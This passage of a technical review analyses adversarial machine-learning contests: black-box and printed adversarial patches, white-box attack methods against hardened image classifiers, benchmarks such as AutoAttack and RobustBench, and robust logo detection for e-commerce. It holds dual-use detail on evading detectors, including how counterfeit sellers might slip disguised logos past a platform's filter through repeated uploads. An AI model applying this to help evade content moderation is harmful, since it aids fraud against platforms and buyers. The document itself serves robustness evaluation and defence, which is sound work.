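It also depends on what the operator reveals to outsiders. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents an attack that needs only the detector's confidence scores. The attack strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantially reduced those by YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. A service that returns a confidence score with every box provides the information this attack needs, unlike a shopping site that only accepts or rejects a listing.

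Even so, a low average success rate can be enough for a seller, who needs to hide only one logo and can keep trying. If each altered photograph independently has a 10% chance of getting past the detector, the probability that at least one of 20 gets through is 88%. An operator could reduce this risk by limiting repeated uploads, or by running detectors from different families and flagging a picture if any of them finds the logo.

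### From image files to printed patches

Contestants edited image files directly. This is the relevant case for a shopping platform, because sellers upload files, although compression might damage lines one pixel wide. The results are a poor guide to how a printed patch would perform in front of a camera, because contestants fitted each patch to a single photograph and controlled the exact value of every pixel. A printed patch has to work from many angles and distances, in changing light.

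In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much less effective adversarial patches are when printed. They built patches for five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup, and tested them on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Pasting the patches into the image files lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printing them on an industrial printer lowered it only to 0.90. One cause was colour, as 99% of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones. Another was camera noise. Even in a laboratory, about 78% of pixels changed between two photographs of the same scene taken 30 seconds apart.

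These attacks used a software library's default settings and were fairly weak. Other published attacks have been more successful. *AdvSerial* trained a clothing pattern on simulated people in many poses and from many viewpoints. In physical tests, the clothing lowered a detector's average confidence from 84% to 39%.

Digital tests can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried to hide cars from a camera about 40 metres above a street. In image files, strips placed around the car worked best, lowering the detector's score for the presence of an object by 86%, against 73% for a patch on the roof. In print, the roof patch lowered the score by 66% to 80%, and the strips by only 25% to 57%. Woo and Lee attribute the roof patch's advantage to its consistent visibility.

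Distance weakens printed patches too. In tests from *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to distances of up to 9 metres.

A complete product can be harder to fool than the detector inside it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that, in tests on commercial driving systems, some published attacks worked every time against particular functions, but most did much worse than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign's location after detecting it, so hiding the sign later achieves little.

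## White-box attacks on hardened models under a fixed computing budget

In the white-box track of the sixth round, in 2021, contestants attacked image classifiers that researchers had hardened with adversarial training, whereas the object detectors in the fourth round had no special protection. The organisers wanted better ways to measure how effective defences like adversarial training are.

### Defences that only looked strong

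Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so a developer who tests with a weak one overestimates the model's robustness. Dong's thesis gives an example involving feature scattering, a form of adversarial training from 2019 that was also among the contest's known targets. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a feature-scattering model kept an accuracy of 70.9% under a 20-step PGD attack, while a model with standard adversarial training kept 50.0%. An attack on the network's internal features then cut the feature-scattering model's accuracy to 37.5%. When Dong counted an image as safe only if the model survived every attack in the test, the ranking reversed, with 37.4% for feature scattering and 48.3% for standard adversarial training.

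A common cause of such errors is gradient masking. Some training methods leave the loss so flat or so jagged around each photograph that its gradient no longer leads towards a wrong answer, even though wrong answers exist within the budget. PGD follows the gradient and gets stuck, so the developer concludes that the model is robust.

The team green hand, which won the track, later published its method in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* and used it to retest 35 CIFAR-10 defences. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 77.7% to 0.9%, and another's fell from 79.7% to 39.8%. About half of the reported figures were accurate to within 0.15 percentage points. Nearly all of those matched the results of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks from 2020, so the defences' developers had probably used it in their own tests.

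### The rules and the score

Each set of 15 targets, known or secret, contained 13 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. Dong and colleagues chose only adversarially trained models because these were the strongest defences at the time. Such models also produce outputs without randomness, and an attacker can always compute their gradients. Choosing them ruled out the crudest kinds of gradient masking, but not the kind that made feature scattering look strong.

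The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Even when contestants didn't know which models they were attacking, the contest was still white-box because their programs, when run by the organisers, could compute gradients from the models' logits. Programs in the companion unrestricted track, which Chen and colleagues describe, had no such access to their targets.

The organisers also limited each program to an average of 100 gradient computations and 200 forward computations per image. A forward computation runs an image through the model to get its logits. Each gradient computation also requires a forward computation, which counted towards the limit of 200. The whole run, over all models, had to finish within three hours on one Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps took less than two hours.

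The score was the models' average error rate, in per cent:

score = 100 × (1/15) · Σᵢ (1/N) · Σⱼ 1[ Mᵢ(A(xⱼ)) ≠ yⱼ ]

Here A is the attack, Mᵢ is one of the 15 models, and xⱼ is one of the N photographs in that model's dataset, with correct label yⱼ. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model misclassifies the altered photograph and 0 otherwise. A final score of about 51 therefore means the models had an average robust accuracy of about 49%.

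The formula also counts photographs that a model gets wrong without any attack, so contestants did not cause all of those errors. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the hardened models on a public leaderboard correctly classified, on average, 87.5% of unaltered photographs on CIFAR-10 and 73.1% on ImageNet. If the contest's models matched those averages, a program that changed nothing would have scored about 14.

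### Finding better starting points

The leading entries were all variations on PGD, and most used many restarts. Restarts help only if each run reaches a different point. But the random noise PGD normally starts from barely changes a hardened classifier's logits, so many runs may end at the same point.

Output diversified initialisation (ODI), which Yusuke Tashiro and two colleagues published in 2020, chooses starting points that differ in their effect on the logits. For each restart, the program does the following:

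1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. Together the weights form a list w.
2. For a few steps, change the photograph in whichever direction raises the weighted sum of its logits, w · f(x), staying within the budget.
3. Start PGD from the result.

With output diversified initialization (ODI), one restart might begin by raising the logit for "ship" and lowering the one for "cat", and the next might do the opposite. Four of the top six teams (Green hand, S3L, Kanra and BalaBala2020) used ODI or a version of it.

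BorderLine, in fourth place, argued that a random direction may not represent one that really leads to a successful attack. Its alternative, random real target sampling (RRT), picks a real photograph at random and moves the original towards that photograph's logits:

v = ∇ₓ [ f(x) · f(x_target) / ( ‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x_target)‖ ) ]

The expression in brackets is the cosine similarity that face recognition systems use, with logits in place of embeddings. If the target is a photograph of a cat, its logits might be high for "cat", fairly high for "dog" and low for "ship", a combination the classifier really produces. A random list of weights might favour "ship" and "frog" together, a combination that hardly any photograph would produce. BorderLine took two steps along the sign of v, then 18 steps of PGD, and drew a new target for every restart.

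Green hand kept the random weights but recorded which ones worked. The team ran ODI with 50 restarts against 11 hardened models and found that the weights behind successful attacks followed a pattern specific to each model. On some models, they lowered the correct label's logit and raised the wrong label's, as expected. On others, they raised the correct label's logit, which the team thought might be a sign of gradient masking. The published program therefore runs one restart with purely random weights, records whether the successful weights for each class were mostly positive or negative, and uses those signs to bias later restarts.

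The team also tested the bias in reverse. For seven of the 11 models, this changed the measured robust accuracy by about half a percentage point or less. For another model, called Interpolation, accuracy was 40.0% with the bias, 42.5% without it and 55.5% with it reversed. The starting direction seems to matter most for models with misleading gradients.

### Shrinking the steps and repairing the loss

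All six teams used large steps at the beginning of a run, to explore, and smaller ones later, to settle on a high value of the loss. Green hand calculated the size of step i in a run of T steps as

ηᵢ = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) (1 + cos(πi/T))

With the team's maximum of 8/255, steps start at 8 brightness levels, shrink to about 4 halfway through the run and end close to zero.

The choice of loss matters because the gradient of the usual one, cross-entropy, can become zero. Suppose the correct label's logit is 120 higher than any other. The probability of a wrong label is then around e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵², which is smaller than the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store. The computer rounds it to zero, which makes the gradient zero. PGD then leaves the input unchanged, and the model looks robust only because its logits are far apart.

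The runner-up, UM-SIAT, avoided this with a loss from LAFEAT, an attack its members had published earlier. If z is the list of logits and z_y the one for the correct label, the loss is

L(z, y) = L_CE( z / ( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ), y )

where L_CE is cross-entropy. The divisor is the correct label's lead over its closest rival. In the example, dividing every logit by 120 reduces the lead to 1. With only two classes, the model would then give the correct label a probability of about 73% instead of practically 100%, and the gradient would be large enough to use. The program has to treat the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the rescaled lead is always exactly 1, whatever the attack does, and following the gradient does nothing to reduce it.

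The full version of LAFEAT also uses the network's hidden layers and, as green hand notes in its paper, requires training new modules for each defence. The contest's rules limited programs to the logits, so UM-SIAT could use only LAFEAT's loss.

UM-SIAT also adjusted its attack to the model. It began with ten steps of a general attack, towards any wrong label, and then tried the three most promising wrong labels separately. If this second phase made accuracy fall sharply, the program treated the model as weakly defended and divided its remaining steps among the top nine wrong labels, which in CIFAR-10 are all the wrong labels there are. Otherwise it used them all for the general attack.

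Other teams varied the loss between restarts. An attack succeeds when the highest wrong logit exceeds the correct one, and the margin is the difference between them. Kanra began each short run by optimizing only one of these two logits, alternating between restarts, and then switched to the margin. BalaBala2020 found that different models were sensitive to different losses, so it chose one of two losses at random for each restart.

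### Spending computation on the undecided images

S3L, which placed third, explained why the allocation of the computing budget mattered. After attacking each model with PGD, the team estimated that attacks succeed easily on about 50% of the photographs and almost never on about 40%. The remaining 10% have adversarial examples that take many steps to find, so the ranking depends on these photographs.

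The estimate is rough. Taken literally, it implies that a perfect attack would score about 60, yet no team reached 53 in any round. But the reasoning still holds if the undecided share is smaller. Suppose a program has 10,000 gradient computations for 100 photographs. If it uses 10 on each of the 90 clear cases, it has 9,100 left for the 10 undecided ones, or 910 each, compared with 100 each under an even split.

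To find hopeless cases early, S3L first attacked every photograph with changes up to twice the permitted size. If the attack failed, the program dropped the photograph. If it succeeded, the program cut the changes back to the permitted size and continued from there. Any change within the permitted limit is also within the doubled one, so a perfect attack that failed at the larger limit could not succeed at the smaller one. S3L's attack had only five steps, so its failure did not prove that a photograph was hopeless, but the team found that the program wrongly dropped only about one photograph in 10,000.

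Green hand used the loss to decide which photographs to drop. It ran 2,000 steps of attack on five models and noticed that photographs on which the attack eventually succeeded usually had a higher loss than the rest. In the published version, the program drops no photographs at first, then a further 10% at each restart until it has dropped 90%, and then fewer at a time until it reaches 97%. The contest entry made 17 restarts of 10 to 60 steps each, so a photograph kept to the end received at least 170 steps, well above the permitted average.

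Deciding when to stop is easier for photographs that the model already misclassifies. UM-SIAT, Kanra and BalaBala2020 used the steps they saved on these to keep attacking photographs that the model still classified correctly. BalaBala2020 also added up the changes that had worked on earlier photographs and tried the total on new ones, which requires no gradients. Kanra used 80% of its computation on very short restarts and the rest on longer runs from the most promising results.

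| Team | Final score | Starting points | Loss | Allocation of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green hand | 51.104 | ODI with a learned bias | Margin, in the later paper | Drops the hardest photographs and lengthens later runs |
| UM-SIAT | 50.961 | Continues from earlier attempts | LAFEAT | Moves steps from fallen photographs to the rest |
| S3L | 50.955 | ODI | Not stated | Drops photographs that survive a doubled budget |
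| BorderLine | 50.895 | RRT | Aims at a new wrong label in each restart | No reallocation described |
| Kanra | 50.888 | ODI with many short runs | Parts of the margin, then all of it | Continues only from the best short runs |
| BalaBala2020 | 50.887 | ODI and a shared change | One of two, at random | Removes easy photographs after 10 steps |

### What a gap of 0.217 points means

The top six teams finished within 0.217 points of each other. In the final, each program made 150,000 attempts, attacking each of 15 models with 10,000 photographs, so first and sixth place were about 325 attempts apart. Fifth and sixth place were one or two attempts apart.

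Because these attacks start from random points, a second run of the same programs could easily have swapped Kanra and BalaBala2020. The order changed between the second round and the final, even though the two rounds differed only in the number of photographs. Among these six teams, BorderLine dropped from second to fourth and S3L rose from fifth to third. Green hand's win was probably not luck, since it led in all three rounds and its lead of 0.143 points over UM-SIAT was almost twice the gap between second and sixth place.

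BorderLine measured how much each part of its attack contributed against the known models:

| Attack | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 | – |
| PGD with ODI | 51.76 | 5.58 |
| Aiming at a new label in each restart | 52.09 | 0.33 |
| Momentum | 52.23 | 0.14 |
| RRT in place of ODI | 52.40 | 0.17 |

BorderLine gained 6.22 points over plain PGD. Of these, 5.58 came from ODI, an already published method, and 0.17 came from the team's own technique.

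A few models may account for much of ODI's 5.58-point average benefit. In green hand's later tests, which gave both attacks 100 steps per photograph, replacing PGD with ODI lowered measured accuracy by about two points or less on 30 of the 35 CIFAR-10 defences. On the other five, including the feature-scattering model, it lowered accuracy by 5 to 33 points.

The close finish may mean that attackers had become good at measuring this kind of defence. The six teams used different losses and spent their steps differently, yet they reached almost the same average. If the models had a large weakness that a better version of PGD could expose, one of these teams would probably have pulled ahead. But every program worked from gradients of the logits, so all of them could have missed the same weakness. AutoAttack provides a partial check because one of its four attacks uses no gradients. Across nearly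 50 models, green hand's published attack and AutoAttack differed by only about 0.1 points on average.

A less favourable reading is that the teams were competing to fit their programs to the computing cap. Much of their ingenuity went into saving steps, and some of it makes sense only under a cap. When a program gives up on a photograph, that photograph counts as correctly classified. This can only overstate the model's robustness, and a developer with ample computing time has no reason to accept that error. Kanra likewise found its 80/20 split by experiment.

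The average of about 49% is therefore more useful than the ranking. It is strictly an upper limit, but the agreement between teams makes a much lower value unlikely for these models. The ranking mostly measures efficiency, which has some practical value because developers can test a model more often if each test takes less computation. But the contest doesn't seem to have uncovered any new weakness in adversarial training.

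### ARES and its leaderboard

ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety) is the Tsinghua library for which contestants wrote their attacks. Dong and his co-workers first presented it in 2020 as RealSafe, with a benchmark of 15 attacks and 16 defences.

In the thesis, Dong warns against ranking defences by a single number. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with the TRADES method was more accurate than one with standard adversarial training when the perturbation budget was 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale (about 13 brightness levels), but less accurate when it was 0.15. Dong therefore plotted accuracy against a range of perturbation budgets and numbers of steps. The contest used one perturbation budget per dataset and one cap on computation. Such fixed limits are less of a problem for ranking attacks than for ranking defences, but an attack that wins with 100 steps might not win with 1,000.

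After the contest, Dong and colleagues set up ARES-Bench, a public leaderboard that tested defences against standard attacks, such as PGD with 100 steps, and against the contest's five best entries. Researchers could upload new attacks as well as new defences, and the organisers promised to maintain the results.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) presents a broader version of ARES-Bench and tests how models cope with natural changes in the data as well as with attacks, a combination most benchmarks rarely studied. According to the paper, some benchmarks can hardly keep up with new models, so their results go out of date.

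ARES may have had the same problem. The library's second version, described in thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, can attack object detectors as well as classifiers and includes tools for training hardened models. As of March 2025, the latest code change was from 15 October 2023, according to ecosyste.ms' *ARES 2.0*, an entry in a directory of open-source software. The code remains public, but the 17-month gap suggests active development had stopped. It is unclear whether the leaderboard still accepts uploads.

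### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the current figures

Most researchers instead use AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced a year before the contest. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and use different losses, one that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one that searches at random without gradients. A photograph counts as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under all four, because attacks with the same success rate can succeed on different photographs. The settings are the same for every model, so developers can't make a defence look better by choosing weak settings.

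AutoAttack needs much more computation than the contest allowed. Against the largest model in green hand's tests, it used about 5,100 forward and 1,300 gradient computations per photograph, while the contest's limits were 200 and 100. Green hand's published attack used about 450 and 220, still more than twice the limits. It produced a slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every model in the study, with about a tenth of the forward computations and a fifth of the gradient computations.

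Even so, AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). One likely reason is that a difference of a tenth of a point seldom changes which defence ranks higher, and switching to a new test would make years of published results harder to compare.

Those results are on RobustBench, a leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every model it lists. *RobustBench* (2020) explains that errors in testing often make models look more robust than they are, and that a common test should make real progress easier to see. The leaderboard covered more than 120 models in its early years. Its maintainers also accept results from attacks that outsiders design for a particular defence, in case developers learn to beat AutoAttack without making their models more robust.

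A different objection is that AutoAttack's pictures are easy to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that several detectors had F1 scores of 92% to 98% on CIFAR-10 photographs altered by AutoAttack, but only 48% to 55% on those altered by two attacks that keep their changes as small as possible. AutoAttack's success rate may therefore overstate the risk it poses to an operator who can reject suspicious uploads, though this filtering may not help against a more careful attacker.

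Bunzel reports that, as of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 75.3% of photographs correctly under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The ImageNet record was 62.1%, with a budget of 4/255. The CIFAR-10 record was about ten points higher than the 65.8% reached by the best of the 35 CIFAR-10 models in green hand's 2022 paper, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

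Both record holders use a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024). It takes an adversarially trained network and adds a filter before each activation function, the step that determines how strongly a feature passes to the next layer. The filter blocks small variations around a feature's average value, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to influence the output. The CIFAR-10 record holder has the same design as a very large network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and is probably a modified version of it.

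Robust models are still less accurate on ordinary photographs. The CIFAR-10 record holder classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best model without adversarial training. On ImageNet the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%. The best ordinary models often have different designs, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

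Some progress has come from outside the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) presents a new final stage for existing robust networks that classifies an image by its distance from typical examples of each class. This stage raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.3% to 60.6% on a sample of ImageNet. The paper uses its own test procedure, so these gains are more informative than a comparison of its scores with the RobustBench records.

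That procedure was necessary because the new stage masks gradients. It switches abruptly between classes partway through the calculation, and PGD can't reliably follow a gradient across the jump. An early version appeared to resist attacks only because of this masking. The researchers therefore attacked two smoother stand-ins for the model, tried the resulting images on the real one, and added an attack that needs no gradients. An attack designed by someone else could still lower the result.

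## The defence rounds: recognising logos and redesigning training data

In March 2021, *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (Su, 2021) advertised the two tracks of the sixth round, in which contestants tried to break other people's classifiers. In the next two rounds, contestants instead built a model or the data to train one, and the organisers supplied the altered pictures. This was partly a return to an older format, since the 2019 challenge had included a defence track.

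A defence is harder to test than an attack because real attackers adapt to it. In both rounds, the organisers scored every entry on a fixed set of images, and there is no sign that they looked for weaknesses in individual entries. The scores therefore measure how well a model handles damage chosen in advance.

### Disguised logos and the Open Brands data

The seventh round, Robust Logo Detection, came closest to Alibaba's own business. Some sellers of counterfeits disguise brand marks to get past the platform's detector. Contestants had to find the logos anyway, draw a box around each one and name the brand.

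The photographs came from Open Brands, which Jin and colleagues compiled at Alibaba. They mapped each logo to its brand, gathered product photographs of every brand from more than four viewpoints, and added pictures that customers had posted in reviews. They used a neural network to find near-duplicates and had people remove unusable pictures. Three annotators then labelled each photograph, and the team kept the label with the best overlap score. The finished collection had 3.1 million labelled logos in 1,216 designs. The larger part of LOGO-Net, which Hoi and colleagues had built five years earlier, had 130,608 labelled logos in 160 designs.

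Contestants received less than half of the photographs, which contained about 1.3 million labelled logos in 515 categories. *Robust Logo Detection in E-Commerce Images by Data Augmentation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the fifth-placed entry and names three difficulties, of which only the last relates to evasion: many brands have few examples, the logos are small, and the pictures contain several types of noise.

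### How mean average precision works

Jia and Wei, whose team came second, report that the test set contained 50,472 disturbed photographs. The metric was mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are right) with recall (the share of the real logos it finds).

For each brand, the scorer sorts the detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list. Suppose the test photographs contain four logos of one brand, and the detector's five boxes for it are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, in that order. Precision is 1 until the detector has found half of the logos and 0.75 when it finds the third, and it never finds the fourth. The usual calculation gives an average precision of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The mAP is the average of these values over all brands, so a brand with 20 logos counts as much as one with 20,000.

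A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box closely enough. The contest measured overlap by IoU (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) and averaged the results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. An error of a few pixels lowers the IoU more for a small logo than for a large one. If a box 20 pixels wide and 20 high is off by two pixels both horizontally and vertically, its IoU is 0.68, and it fails six of the ten thresholds. A box ten times as wide and high with the same error has an IoU of 0.96 and passes them all.

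### What helped the second-placed detector

Jia and Wei's team scored 0.6508, or 65.08 on the percentage scale that other entrants used. They started from Cascade R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that refines its boxes in several stages, and added five things, in this order:

| Addition | Main purpose | Reported gain in mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Modules from DetectoRS, a detector that processes a picture's features twice | General accuracy | About 8 |
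| Training and testing at several picture sizes | Small logos | About 3.9 |
| Equalization loss | Rare brands | About 16.1 |
| Noise, rain, fog and blur in the training photographs | Disturbed pictures | Less than the others |
| Lowering the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them | Keeping more small logos | Not stated |

If these gains are percentage points, the first three add up to 28, so the basic detector can't have scored much above 37. More than half of that improvement came from the equalization loss.

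The loss corrects a side effect of ordinary training. Each labelled logo raises the detector's score for its own brand and lowers the scores for the other 514. A brand with 50 examples therefore gets 50 pushes up and more than a million pushes down, and the detector learns hardly ever to name it. The remedy is to track g, the ratio of a brand's accumulated upward pushes to its downward ones, and to reweight both:

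upward weight = 1 + 4 × (1 − f(g))

downward weight = f(g)

f(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(g − 0.8)))

If the downward pushes on a brand add up to five times the upward ones, g is 0.2. The loss then multiplies new upward pushes by almost 5 and new downward ones by less than 0.001. When the two totals are equal (g = 1), the weights are about 1.3 and 0.9, so the pushes change little.

This mechanism does not address attackers. *Equalization Loss V2* (Tan, 2021) tested it on LVIS, an ordinary object-detection benchmark, where it beat an earlier version by 14 to 18 points on rare categories.

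### Robustness or ordinary detection?

Fuxing Leng's winning entry supports the same conclusion. In *A Gradient Balancing Approach for Robust Logo Detection*, Leng (2021) attributed the detector's weakness to the imbalance between common and rare brands, then reweighted each brand's gradients and gradually introduced altered training pictures. The survey *Deep Learning for Logo Detection* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares four entries and lists the same equalization loss for all of them. One came from a team called Green Hand, probably the winner of the object-detection round and the white-box track.

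Leng's detector scored 70.24 on the first leaderboard and 63.88 on the second, which contained adversarial images. The fifth-placed team scored 64.64 in the preliminary round and 61.26 in the final. These falls of 6.4 and 3.4 points are the closest thing to a measurement of how much the disturbances lowered scores, but they are rough because the photographs changed between the stages and the fifth-placed team also changed its settings.

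Jia and Wei's score of 65.08 is higher than the winner's final score of 63.88, so it probably comes from the first leaderboard. But they describe their test photographs as disturbed, so the first leaderboard may also have included altered pictures. The falls in score would then understate the damage.

Jia and Wei argue that resizing a picture breaks up the structure of an adversarial perturbation, so testing at several sizes should make a detector more robust. This is plausible, but testing at several sizes also helps with small logos, and their comparison has no control because it covers only disturbed pictures. Scoring the same detectors on the same photographs before and after the disturbance would separate the two effects. Outsiders can't easily do this, because Hou and colleagues list Open Brands as not public.

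Nor can the contest scores be set against Jin and colleagues' own results, although the survey puts them in one table. Jin and colleagues' best detector scored 66.4, but on undisturbed photographs with 1,216 logo designs, sampled evenly. (The survey gives 60.4, the score of a smaller version.)

On this evidence, the round mainly tested ordinary detection on difficult data and, to a lesser extent, robustness. Jia and Wei call their noisy, rainy, foggy and blurred training pictures adversarial examples, but they didn't choose those changes by attacking a model. This may matter little to a platform, since the real advertisers that Yuan and colleagues studied also relied on changes like blur and noise.

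Better evidence that altered training pictures help comes from a similar contest in May 2022, whose organiser is uncertain. Tong, Cheung and Yu (2022), in *ICME 2022 Few-Shot Logo Detection Top 9 Solution*, had only 50 labelled photographs for each of 50 logo categories in the first stage. They rotated the photographs, blended pairs of them, distorted their colours and applied a standard set of random changes. The first three of these, with the fourth added only on their own validation photographs, gave these results:

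| Test photographs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training set | 65.8 | 70.5 |
| Contest's test set, with adversarial images | 56 | About 65 |

The gain was almost twice as large on the contest's photographs, which suggests that the changes helped with the disturbances as well as the shortage of data. The held-back set had only 250 photographs, so the exact difference is uncertain. Colour distortion, which included blur and noise, contributed most. Jia and Wei may have gained less because they had far more data and added their altered pictures after most of their other improvements.

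### A contest in which the data changed

The round at the AAAI conference in early 2022 dropped detectors and returned to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It was the eighth round, named as Security AI Challenger VIII in the notes to the winning code.

The training-data round took its format from a competition that Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, launched in 2021. In most contests, everyone gets the same data and tries to build the best model. *DataPerf* (2022), whose authors helped create Ng's competition, describes a format in which everyone gets the same model and tries to improve the data. According to *Augment & Valuate* (2021), entrants in Ng's competition started with about 3,000 handwritten Roman numerals, some noisy or wrongly labelled, and could submit up to 10,000 images to train a fixed network.

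Alibaba and Tsinghua applied the idea to robustness. AAAI (2022) sets out how the contest worked:

1. Contestants submitted at most 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's normal training set, with a label for each. A label could divide its weight between classes, such as 70% cat and 30% dog.
2. The organisers trained two networks on the images, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and scored them on a private test set.
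3. The best 50 entrants went on to a second stage with two other networks and a new test set. They could no longer change their images.

In both stages, contestants could choose some training settings: the optimiser (the method that updates the network's parameters), the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data. Liu and colleagues, who finished eighth, gained 2 to 3 points by repeatedly lowering the learning rate and then resetting it. Their final score was less than two points behind the fourth-placed team's, so settings like these could have decided places near the top.

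### Four parts corruption, one part attack

Zhong and colleagues, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, came fourth with a simple method. They adversarially perturbed 10,000 of their 50,000 images and corrupted the other 40,000, leaving none clean.

Common corruptions are changes that need no attacker, such as rain, snow, frost, blur or sensor noise. Training against them is easier than adversarial training because the developer minimises the average loss over randomly chosen corruptions instead of the loss under the worst possible change. Zhong and colleagues picked one of 14 kinds of corruption at random for each image.

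They made the adversarial images using techniques from the earlier attack rounds. They ran 300 steps against five networks at once, with momentum, input diversity and smoothing, so that the images would transfer to whatever networks the organisers chose. They made two perturbations for each image, one limited by its largest pixel change and the other by its overall size, and added them together.

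| Stage | Original CIFAR-10 | Zhong and colleagues | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75.23 | 98.96 | Third |
| Two | 63.31 | 85.19 | Fourth |

A score of 98.96 is surprisingly high for a test that included adversarial images. One possible reason is that Zhong and colleagues drew their images from all 60,000 in CIFAR-10, including the 10,000 that researchers normally reserve for testing. Part of the first test set came from those 10,000, and the organisers recommended against using them but apparently didn't forbid it. Liu and colleagues write that the second test set also came from those 10,000. But they say they used only the normal training images, and they still beat the baseline by 20 points, so the overlap probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

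In *Data-Centric Robust Learning on ML Models*, the winners, Wang and Fang, also merged corrupted images with adversarial ones they made by attacking a "teacher" model. They competed as Kanra, the name of the team that had finished fifth in the white-box track.

### How the test set shaped the recipe

Zhong and colleagues say they left out clean images partly because these made up only 4.55% of the second test set. Liu and colleagues list 18 types of corruption and three adversarial settings, which appear to make up the rest. If the organisers used the same number of images for each of these 21 categories and for the clean set, clean images would make up 1/22 of the test set, which matches the reported 4.55%. Corrupted images would then make up about 82% and adversarial ones about 14%, a ratio of six to one. The fourth-placed recipe used a ratio close to this, at four to one.

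The team can't have derived the recipe from that figure if the organisers kept to their rules, because contestants had to finalise their images before the second stage. More likely, the team found it by trying different mixtures on the first leaderboard.

How much clean images mattered also depends on the scoring formula, and the accounts differ. AAAI describes the score as the classification rate on the test set, which implies that every image counted equally. In both contestants' papers, the score is the average of the accuracies on clean, corrupted and adversarial images, so clean accuracy makes up a third of it however few clean images there are. Zhong and colleagues' explanation makes sense only if every image counted equally, but their published accuracies don't settle which formula was used. The official score of 85.19 is closer to the 83.5 those accuracies give if every image counts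 equally, while the official baseline of 63.31 is closer to the 65.0 given by averaging the three accuracies.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Liu and colleagues trained the two second-stage networks on 50,000 images altered in a single way and tested them on the official images. The table shows averages for the two networks, and its last column gives the score recalculated assuming 22 equal batches.

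| Training images | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Score, three kinds weighted equally | Score, every image weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 62.3% | 37.6% | 66.4 | 60.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 69.8% | 64.7% | 76.1 | 70.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 97.0% | 72.1% | 53.7% | 74.3 | 70.8 |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 80.4% | 52.0% | 79.6% | 70.6 | 57.0 |
| PGD, budget 16/255 | 52.4% | 40.7% | 70.7% | 54.6 | 45.3 |
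| One-step attack, budget 8/255 | 42.0% | 27.4% | 31.1% | 33.5 | 28.6 |

Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while Gaussian noise changes pixels by random amounts that are mostly small. Training on PGD images gives by far the best accuracy on adversarial images, but it makes the networks worse at handling corruption. As a result, it beats training on unaltered data when the three kinds of image have equal weight, but does worse when each individual image has equal weight. A contestant who chose PGD only for its accuracy on adversarial images would have finished badly.

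The one-step attack did worst, even on adversarial images. Liu and colleagues think its images are weaker as attacks and lose more of the original content. Another possible cause is that one-step changes follow a simple pattern that depends on the correct label. A network can learn to recognise the pattern instead of the object, and then fail when the pattern is absent.

### What "adversarial accuracy" meant here

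Plain Gaussian noise raised accuracy on the adversarial images from 37.6% to 64.7%. Zhong and colleagues' recipe averaged only 60.4% on the same two networks, despite its 10,000 carefully built adversarial images. The recipe did much better than Gaussian noise on corrupted images, 86.8% against 69.8%, and those images probably carried most of the points.

The success of random noise suggests that the adversarial test images were fairly easy to resist. The organisers made them by attacking other models, so the attacks had to transfer to the contestants' networks. A white-box attack, which searches for each network's own weaknesses, would probably do far more damage. The 60% figure is therefore not comparable with the robust accuracies of up to 75.3% on the RobustBench leaderboard, which come from attacks on the model itself.

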